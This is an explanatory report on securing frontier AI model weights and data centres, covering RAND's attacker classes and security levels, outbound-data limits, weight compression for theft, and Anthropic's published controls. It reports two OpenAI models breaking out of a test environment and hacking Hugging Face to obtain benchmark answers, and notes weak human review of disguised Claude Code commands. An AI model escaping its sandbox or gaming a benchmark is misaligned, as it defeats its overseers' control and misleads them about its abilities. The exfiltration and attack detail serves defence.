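# Baseline security for frontier AI: protecting model weights and data centres, limiting self-deployment, and why developers do or do not adopt it

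## What is protected, from whom, and how protection is graded

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers, or simply developers. Much of a developer's security work resembles that of any technology company, such as managing passwords, securing laptops, updating software and locking doors. But a developer also holds a set of files containing most of what it has paid to create, and a thief who copies those files can use them almost immediately.

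A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are stored in files. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model's outputs are good. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning AI chips and the data centres that house them. Once training ends, anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model.

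### Why one stolen copy is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, concentrated on weights because they hold the result of the compute, data and years of work on methods that go into training a model. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and compute to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The report put the cost of the compute at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

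The thief also escapes most of the developer's supervision. A developer that offers its model over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers send requests and get answers through a website or an API (an interface for other programs), so the developer can screen and log the traffic and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. These controls run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the same point about weights that developers publish on purpose: it is harder to monitor what people do with a model when they run it on their own computers.

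Some safeguards remain in a model even if its weights are stolen. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that protections of this kind are often part of the weights. But an attacker who has the weights can easily remove these protections, as experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggest. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for less than $200 of compute, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could also weaken a model's refusals.

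Those experiments used older and smaller models than today's, and the price for a current model may well be higher. But it would have to be enormously higher to matter to someone who has avoided paying for the training run. The developer also cannot patch or recall a stolen copy.

### Four losses that are easy to confuse

Theft of weights is only one way a developer can lose what it has built, and defences against it do much less to prevent the others.

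Thieves can steal a developer's research methods as well as its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the 2024 work, covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so this know-how is very valuable to a rival. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method does not give the thief a working model, and it is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But a well-equipped rival can apply it to every model it builds from then on.

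Methods are also much harder to guard. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can be kept on a few controlled servers, while a method may be short enough to pass on in a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry security task force, gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Securing the servers that hold model weights would not have prevented this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, treat weight protection as a foundation for protecting methods, partly because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

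Someone can copy a model through its outputs without breaking in. In distillation, they send the model many questions, collect the answers, and train another model to imitate them. They never hold the original weights and still have to pay for a training run, though a cheaper one than the original. Nevo and colleagues include distillation in their list of attacks, along with extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct a model by querying it. Weight security offers only limited protection against these attacks, for instance by capping how many queries one account may send, because a company that sells a model's answers has to keep providing them.

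An attacker can also sabotage a model without stealing anything, by corrupting its training data or tampering with the model itself. Thiergart expects the temptation to do this to grow as AI systems take over more of AI research, since a rival's setback at the wrong moment could be permanent. She notes that covert sabotage might show up only as gradual underperformance. Nevo and colleagues left sabotage outside their scope. Some measures against theft also help against sabotage, such as regularly checking machines against a known good configuration, but keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent an attacker from corrupting the model.

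### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

To learn what a defence must stop, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched public records of real attacks. They identified 38 "attack vectors", distinct routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. Most have been used in documented attacks. The researchers included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

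| Kind of attack | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated; using a flaw its maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day") |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the data |
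| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation; a prompt that causes the system to run code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that leak from equipment |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting outside code that the developer builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

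Many of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

The routes to stealing model weights are largely independent of each other. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed technician or a forgotten backup. Closing one route does not make up for leaving another open, which is why RAND is wary of any defence that relies on a single strong measure.

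### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

Which of the 38 routes matter depends on the attacker. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it and has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably defeat attacks of the matching class.

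| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: likely stops most such efforts |
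| OC3, organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one person with inside access | A well-known criminal hacking group; a disgruntled employee | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on routine business | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
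| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | One of the handful of operations a leading state cares about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of them |

An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 operation, and an OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer should expect to face one eventually, while OC5 operations are rare by definition.

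OC3 groups crime syndicates with insiders, who are people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors, who misuse it by choice or under coercion. The two are very different, since an insider may have little money and no hacking skill. RAND puts them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, SL2 makes no allowance for insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

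The experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with ordinary defences. If a route scored above 1 for a class, the matching security level has to guard against it. Eight routes were probably out of reach for every class below OC4 but feasible for states (the report's summary gives "about a dozen"). A company is most likely to overlook these routes, because it wouldn't have encountered them in attacks by ordinary criminals.

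### What a level does and doesn't tell you

For each level, RAND also lists measures that a system at that level would probably need. The lists are the experts' best guess at what it takes to stop a given attacker, and RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A system that implements every measure listed under SL3 does not necessarily reach SL3, because the level is defined by the attacker that the system would stop.

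Two developers could implement every measure on the same list and still deserve different ratings, because one of them has a stray copy of the weights. According to Thiergart, weights were still sometimes on researchers' own laptops as late as May 2025. A developer might also skip a listed measure and reach the same protection by other means.

Security levels also apply to individual systems, and a company has several. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, public service through an API, and installation on a customer's premises. A model present in all five is only as secure as the weakest of them. A statement that a company "is at SL3" should therefore specify the model and the setting.

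Higher ratings deserve less confidence. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. An outside reviewer can more or less check a claim to have reached SL2. Assessing a claim to SL4 requires a view about attackers' secret capabilities, on which well-informed people differ widely.

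### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though attackers had breached AI companies in other ways. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irretrievably. They cite a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Whether these leaks count as theft depends partly on the definition, but leaked copies are as impossible to recall as stolen ones.

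There have been many incidents in the year since then, but no publicly confirmed theft of weights. Outsiders used Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, but did not take the model itself. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that they got in using information from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that they were after the answers to a benchmark. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme. Even the most alarming coverage, from early December, treats theft as a future danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly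 Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below SL3, and mentions no stolen model.

How reassuring that is depends on the thief. A criminal who sold the weights or posted them online would probably get noticed, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that this hasn't happened to a leading closed model. A state would keep the theft quiet, and the victim may never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Nevo and colleagues note that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

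Suppose, hypothetically, that you initially thought there was a 20% chance that somebody had stolen a frontier model. If 90% of thefts come to light, hearing of none should lower your estimate to about 2%. If only 10% come to light, it should lower your estimate to only about 18%. State operations look much more like the second case, so the public record supports some confidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, but very little that states haven't.

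### Two tests for a baseline

A baseline is the set of security measures that every frontier developer would be expected to have, whatever its rivals do. A measure belongs in the baseline if it stops a common or severe attack and adds little expense, work or delay.

An attack meets the first test if it is either common or severe. Attacks that exploit outdated software or use stolen passwords are common, because thousands of people can carry them out and a developer will face them constantly. "Severe" needs a narrow definition, since every route on RAND's list leads towards the weights and a loose one would include them all. An attack is severe if it would give the attacker a complete copy of the weights with few further obstacles, as when an insider can simply download the file.

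The second test covers more than the purchase price, because an almost free measure may still slow down every researcher who works with a model, and in a competitive industry a month's delay can cost more than the equipment. Nevo and colleagues found that cost and effort rise steeply from one level to the next. They also listed a few urgent measures and thought most could be achieved within about a year if given priority. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise found that the two lowest levels of their separate scale for research methods add little burden to daily work, while the two highest would probably change how a company operates.

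A measure that fails the second test may still be necessary for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it can't be something a developer adopts regardless of what its competitors do or who pays. A baseline also doesn't have to match one of RAND's levels. Each measure has to be tested separately, because a cheap SL4 measure can qualify even when an expensive SL3 measure does not.

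## Keeping model weights from being copied

Programs have to read a model's weights whenever the model is trained, tested or used, so developers can't cut off all access to them. Protecting the weights mostly means letting fewer people and programs read them, and then making it hard for those that still can to copy them elsewhere.

### Who can read the weights at each stage

During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of AI chips while the training program adjusts them. The program regularly saves a complete copy of the weights to storage, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. The program can read all of the weights, and usually the engineers who debug it and the administrators of the machines it runs on can too. A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and a late one may be nearly as good as the finished model.

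After training, the weights go into storage. Researchers load them to test the model, fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) or study how it works internally. RAND points out that popular software for this kind of research gives its user full access to the weights. Backup systems and automated jobs that move files can often read them too, and a cloud provider's staff may also be able to if the developer rents its storage.

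The last stage is serving, or running the model to answer requests. Customers see only the answers, but every group of machines that serves the model needs its own copy of the weights in memory to produce each word. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models at this stage, describes serving as spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations, with the same weights in place for millions of requests. An intruder therefore has more places to try than during training, and the file doesn't change during the theft.

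Some of the places that store model weights belong to other companies. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security standard requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

Every copy of the weights needs guarding, so it helps to have few. Under RAND's SL2 measures, the developer keeps weights on servers, not laptops, and either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving. The machines there aren't used for less secure work or shared with other companies. Employees can't make extra copies for convenience. If the company needs another copy, for example for a new data centre, several people have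 to approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

Centralising the weights mainly stops hackers and criminals who would otherwise find a poorly guarded copy. RAND gives examples of similar thefts outside AI. Thieves stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop holding personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment. An AI developer's equivalent weak spots would be forgotten copies, such as old checkpoints and temporary copies that a researcher never deleted.

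Limiting how many people can read the weights also reduces the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, independently of the others. If 1,000 accounts can read the weights, the attacker will almost certainly take over at least one. With 100 accounts the chance is 63%, and with 20 it is 18%.

For SL3, RAND suggests limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 who can work on the weights directly inside an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. These numbers are judgement calls, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about them. Some thought weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

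Accounts used by programs are easy to overlook. A backup job or testing service may have permanent permission to read the weights but no human owner who would notice a strange login. The passwords and keys for these accounts also tend to end up in code. RAND cites the discovery of dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud in publicly downloadable software packages. It recommends that the security team track what each person, service and process can access, and remove permissions that are no longer necessary. At SL3, nobody has standing access, which is permission that stays active even when its holder isn't using it.

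Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this developers do. In a statement on security for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its models without its direct approval, but it could keep that promise whether it approved 20 people or 2,000. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators roughly how many people have each type of access, including access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

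Reducing the number of people who can read the weights works well against criminals who steal passwords, but less well if the count omits the most powerful accounts. Several of RAND's experts described "break glass" access, which lets a few people in technical operations, legal or compliance roles bypass the normal controls in an emergency. Such an account may give access to every encryption key at once, and its owner may have little technical training.

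### A second person for every request

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. The key and the second approval stop someone with only a stolen password, or a disgruntled engineer acting alone, from reaching the weights.

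RAND applies the same rule to the software that guards the weights. At least two people have to approve any change to it, since someone who can secretly rewrite it doesn't need to request access. At SL4, at least 24 hours must also pass between proposing a change and putting it into effect. Without the wait, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

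Two dishonest employees can defeat two-person approval, and so can an override that lets someone skip it when work is urgent. Boredom may be a more common problem. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, says that employees' review of commands proposed by Claude Code, the company's coding tool, appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a bad command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands they see are harmless. Approving access to weights is a different task, but someone who approves fifty honest requests each week could easily stop checking them carefully. Two-person approval therefore works better when few people need the weights.

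### Encryption, and where it stops

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. For SL2, RAND calls for strong (256-bit) encryption wherever the weights are stored, a dedicated system to hold the keys, and no unencrypted weights on public channels. These ordinary techniques protect the weights from a thief who finds a discarded disk, taps a cable or downloads a file from a misconfigured server.

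Encrypting model weights does not protect them from a thief who also has the key, and companies often lose control of their keys. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token covered more files than intended. If a backup exposed in this way contained the keys to model weights, anyone who had also copied the encrypted weights could decrypt them.

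Ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the serving software has to decrypt the weights before using them. An attacker who controls the serving machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing, which protects data during use, is meant to prevent this.

### Interfaces that return answers and never files

Most people who work with a model don't need its weights. The developer can give them a tool that lets them do their work with the model without receiving the weights file. At SL3, RAND would have even authorised users work through such a tool.

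A customer-facing service accepts text and returns text. Researchers who fine-tune a model could use two functions, one that runs data forward through the model and returns the result, and another that runs corrections backward and returns only those for the input. Users who want to run their own code could upload it to a server that holds the weights and sends back output only at a very low rate, such as RAND's example of 400 kilobytes an hour. Engineers who need the most flexibility could do whatever they liked with the weights in a room with no network connection, as long as no electronic devices went in or out.

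This is one of the few measures that can stop an insider with a legitimate reason to use the model from copying its weights, or an outsider who has taken over that person's laptop. It also makes the number of people with access less contentious, because a developer can let hundreds of researchers use a model if none of them can copy it. However, existing research software has to change, and teams used to opening and inspecting the weights directly will notice the difference immediately.

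A badly designed interface can still leak weights. RAND gives the example of a function that looks up a single weight, which seems harmless, but anyone can call it repeatedly until they have all of them. Even the ordinary text service can leak some information, since researchers have used normal customer access to recover one small part of several OpenAI models' weights. A narrow interface also can't stop distillation, which needs only the model's answers. The program behind the interface has full access to the weights, so a serious bug in it defeats the interface's protection. RAND therefore recommends that the program be simple and use as little outside code as possible.

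### Vetting and watching insiders

Some people will always have deeper access, if only to maintain the access controls. RAND's insider programme for SL3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Employees also learn how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. There is some evidence that reporting is useful. According to a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. However, the figure covers only people who were caught, and they were probably less careful than those who weren't.

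Monitoring gives a developer another chance to catch someone trying to copy the weights. Software can flag unusual volumes of data, odd working patterns or a sudden jump in connections, and security staff can review a sample of people's interactions with the weights by hand. RAND also recommends telling employees about the monitoring, since part of the aim is to deter them. A developer can also put a fake copy of the weights on a server that nobody has reason to visit, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens the file. Many of RAND's experts thought such traps were ineffective.

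These measures are most useful against someone acting alone out of anger or greed. A foreign agent who joined the company with a clean record and a plausible career is much harder to stop, and Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate that risk. Screening every six months also won't reveal a threat made against an employee's family between screenings, which is one reason they ask whether employees have a confidential way to report being targeted. They suggest that developers describe their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because publishing the details would help the people those defences are meant to stop.

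### Hiring people to break in

The measures described so far need testing, because planners tend to miss weaknesses in their own plans. For SL2, RAND calls for an accredited outside company to review the system and try to break in. SL3 testing is much more demanding. An elite team gets a substantial budget, the system's design and code, and a set of employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. Delaney and colleagues would add a scenario in which the insider has help from a foreign intelligence service.

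Testing at SL4 includes a program inside the protected system that constantly tries to contact an address on the internet. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed somewhere. Many classified government networks already do this. One expert told RAND that such networks, which are among the most carefully isolated, had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

Testing stops an attack only if someone fixes what the testers find. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that outside audits of an early design for its controls had produced important suggestions, and that it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to those controls. A clean result shows only that one team with a certain budget and a few weeks couldn't get in. That is decent evidence about criminals of similar skill, but weak evidence about a state that has been collecting undisclosed software flaws for years.

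### What a limit on outgoing data can buy

An intruder who gets past all of these measures and reaches the weights still has to transfer the file out. Model weights are much larger than most valuable secrets, so a developer can make theft harder by capping how much data can leave the machines that hold them. Engineers call this egress control.

The weights of a hypothetical model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time in which someone could copy the weights over that connection.

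| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy one-tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | About 44 hours | About 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 185 days | About 18.5 days |

At the fastest of these speeds, the weights are gone before anyone has read the alert. At the slowest, the developer has half a year to notice. But the delay is only useful if somebody is looking. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, treat detection as a fixed chance per day, and the same approach gives these results for a limit of 1 megabit per second:

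| Chance of noticing on any given day | Caught before a full copy leaves | Caught before a tenth-size copy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 84% | 17% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 61% |

Brown and colleagues used 0.1% in their calculations, assuming that a skilled intruder would try to avoid notice. If that's right, the thief is very likely to succeed even under a very tight limit, so the developer has to tighten the limit and improve monitoring together. A tighter limit makes monitoring easier, because a theft stands out more on a connection that normally carries very little data. Anthropic adds that setting up its limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

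How low can the limit go? That depends on what the machines are for. A cluster (a group of machines working together) that only stores weights or runs experiments sends out little more than results and logs, and might manage with 1 megabit per second. A cluster that serves the public has to send every customer their answers. Brown and colleagues estimate what an average user of a chatbot receives in a day and assume about 100 million daily users. From those figures one can work out the average traffic for the whole service, and how long 2 terabytes would take at that speed:

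| What each user receives per day | Average traffic for the service | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 278 megabits per second | 16 hours |
| Text and one image | 14 gigabits per second | 19 minutes |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 281 gigabits per second | 57 seconds |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 10.7 terabits per second | 1.5 seconds |

So a text service of that size sends its customers more data every day than the model contains. The limit has to exceed normal traffic, with room for busy hours, and an intruder can try to hide the copying in honest customers' traffic. The estimates for text may also be too low now, because many people use models as agents that write far more than ten pages a day.

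This is a good reason to keep the weights in few clusters and to separate the clusters that serve customers from those that don't. If a research cluster also answers customers' questions, its limit has to rise several hundredfold. Spreading the service across more clusters lowers the limit for each one. With a hundred clusters sharing the text service equally, each would need about 2.8 megabits per second, and a full copy would take 67 days to leave any one of them. But an attacker would have a hundred places to try, and all of them would have to be monitored. Each would also need spare capacity in case another failed, so the hundred limits would add up to more than the single limit they replaced.

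Developers can also reduce the amount of data that leaves the machines holding the main model. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and voice on separate servers, so that the cluster with the language model's weights sends out only text-sized data. *Aggressive Compression* also mentions an earlier proposal to compress the model's answers before they leave, which would allow a lower limit on outgoing data for the same number of customers.

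RAND's targets are far stricter than any of this. At SL4, hardware would cap everything leaving the protected system at a small share of the weights per year, with 5% as an example. For the 2-terabyte model, that comes to about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 1/11,000 of the text service's traffic. RAND reports that its experts debated such limits heatedly. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Judging by these figures, both groups could be right about different machines, because a storage or research cluster can work under a limit low enough to really slow a thief, while a popular public service needs a much higher one.

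Output quotas for individual researchers also need a cap on their combined output. RAND suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one account would need more than 160 years to remove 2 terabytes, but all 50 together would need only 40 months, or four months for a copy a tenth of the size.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes what helps defenders and attackers when someone tries to steal weights through a serving cluster. Defenders are helped by the size of the weights and by knowing that normal traffic is nearly all text, while attackers are helped by the enormous number of requests that customers are entitled to make. The paper does not cover theft through an employee's laptop or theft of the hardware, and a limit on outbound traffic can't stop someone from physically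 carrying out a drive.

### How small can a stolen copy be?

All of these times depend on the size of the copy, which a thief can reduce by compressing the weights. RAND warned in 2024 that developers should plan for a copy no more than a tenth of the size of the weights in memory. Brown and colleagues studied how much a thief could compress them. Earlier methods had managed about fourfold compression with little loss, but they aim to produce a model that runs efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training.

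The strongest result is for Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with public weights. The researchers compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, about a fourteenfold reduction (the paper gives sixteenfold). After a repair that used roughly 0.01% as much data as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits, the score fell to 48.4%. The tenfold reduction in the arithmetic above starts from one byte (8 bits) per parameter, so it corresponds to 0.8 bits, which is between these two results and would probably lower the score by a few points.

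The damage was worse for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, whose score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, although the researchers used only a twentieth as much data to repair it. The paper's most alarming figure, compression of 100-fold or more, has much thinner support. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers didn't fully test whether the model still worked. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would be bad for frontier developers, but nobody has published a test on a frontier model.

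The effect of compression on theft time was calculated, not tested in a real data centre. The calculation assumes a GPT-4-sized model of 1.8 trillion parameters, an intruder who already has access to the serving machines, and 32-fold compression. At the study's upper estimates of how much data could leave unnoticed, stealing a full-size copy from a text-only service would take about 6,000 days, and stealing a compressed copy about 188 days. For a service that also sends images, the times are 118 days and about four days. The headline claim that compression turns months into days fits the service that sends images. Adding images speeds up the theft even more than compression does, so a developer has some control over how long the theft takes, even if the thief compresses the weights.

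The researchers then tested three defences. One trained the model to make its weights harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3–10%. Another rearranged the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. An attacker who knew about the rearrangement could easily undo it for a single layer, but recovering a whole model this way looked much harder.

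The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to compute on one chip, and the researchers could still read it perfectly after further training. They considered it the most promising of the three, but they tested it on only one layer and didn't test whether a thief could remove it.

A watermark also helps only after the weights have been stolen. If the developer finds a stolen copy, the watermark helps it work out which data centre or server the copy came from, and perhaps take the thief to court. That is useful if a criminal posts the weights online, but not if a state quietly runs the model on its own computers, because the developer will never get a copy to examine. The watermark may be worth having anyway, since it takes only a tenth of a second, but a developer that adopts it still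 needs every measure that prevents the weights from being stolen.

### Anthropic's published controls

Anthropic has described its weight security in more detail than most companies would. The *Sabotage Risk Report* lists ten notable controls, grouped here by what they are for:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Stop or slow the removal of weights | Limits on outgoing data; a technical block on saving weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
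| Keep one person or account from acting alone | A second employee's approval for access |
| Make stolen credentials less useful | Hardware security keys; approved company devices only; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; rejection of requests from outside approved networks |
| Keep malicious software out and contain intruders | Only approved programs run on employees' devices; separation between parts of the network |
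| Notice an attack | Central logs with automatic detection of unusual activity |

Four of the ten measures deal with stolen credentials, which makes sense because attackers use them so often. Most of the others are also standard practice at security-conscious companies, but the outbound limits are not. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it expected to lower them enough to make theft before detection very difficult. The February 2026 list claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic has also said that it may eventually have to move weights onto networks with no outside connection.

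The list contains almost no numbers, omitting the outbound limit, the number of clusters that hold weights and the number of people who can request access. Some secrecy is reasonable, since attackers could use this information. But the value of an outbound limit depends almost entirely on the number, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's would delay a thief by months or only hours. The details also go out of date quickly. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later report from the company, the weight-security appendix was among the parts that changed, largely because of concern about AI's hacking abilities.

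Anthropic's controls are meant to protect against most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups and corporate spies, and against unsophisticated insiders. State attacks that use previously unknown software flaws are out of scope. So are "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines broadly as any insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these people, but the company doesn't claim that its controls would stop them. RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders as well as criminal groups, so by Anthropic's description the February 2026 programme covered only part of that level.

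## Securing the data centres and the chips

Two-person approval, encryption and outbound limits run on computers, and someone who controls those computers can turn these protections off. An attacker could gain that control by altering the low-level software on a circuit board, bribing a technician or tampering with a server before it reaches the data centre. Developers therefore have to secure the data centres and chips too, although other companies make or own most of them.

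### How an AI data centre differs from an ordinary one

An ordinary data centre runs many unrelated jobs on separate servers, and much of its traffic goes to and from the outside world. In an AI data centre, thousands of accelerators (chips specialised for AI, mostly GPUs) may work on one job and constantly exchange data. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, compare these sites with scientific supercomputers. Their draft, numbered SP 800-239, comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study, looks at where existing security standards fail to fit sites that train frontier models. Between them, they cover these differences:

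| Feature of an AI data centre | Weakness it creates |
|---|---|
| Thousands of accelerators on one job | Hardware fails daily or even hourly, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault |
| Very fast links between machines | Inspection equipment can't keep up with the traffic inside |
| Management controllers on the servers | Whoever controls them can take over the machines beneath their operating systems |
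| Many component suppliers, few makers of AI chips | Attackers have many places to plant a backdoor, and buyers have little power to demand better security |
| Rented or shared capacity | Another customer, or the owner's staff, may be able to reach the weights |
| Training across several sites | Data crosses long-distance cables that attackers could tap |

Companies usually inspect traffic where it enters the building or passes between parts of the network, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that the fast internal networks linking accelerators have no such inspection points. Even when an alarm is correct, isolating the suspicious machines may halt an expensive training run. Keeping attackers out of the cluster is therefore especially important.

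### The site and its staff

Someone standing next to a server can remove a drive or attach a device to a cable, which a remote hacker cannot do. Fences, guards and locked doors stop ordinary thieves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes much further because it is meant to stop the top-priority operations of leading states. It borrows from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and people must enter through interlocking doors that stop others following them in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without authorisation needs an escort.

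The enclosure also has to block radio waves. Electronics give off faint signals that vary with what they are computing, and an attacker with a sensitive receiver might work out an encryption key from them. The standard requires the systems that process the most sensitive models to be kept in shielded racks, which reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 security experts, judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. It is hard to say how urgent this is, though, because independent researchers have trouble testing chips whose designs are secret. Bribing a technician takes far less skill than reading a chip's emissions, so escorts and two-person rules help against many more attackers than shielding does.

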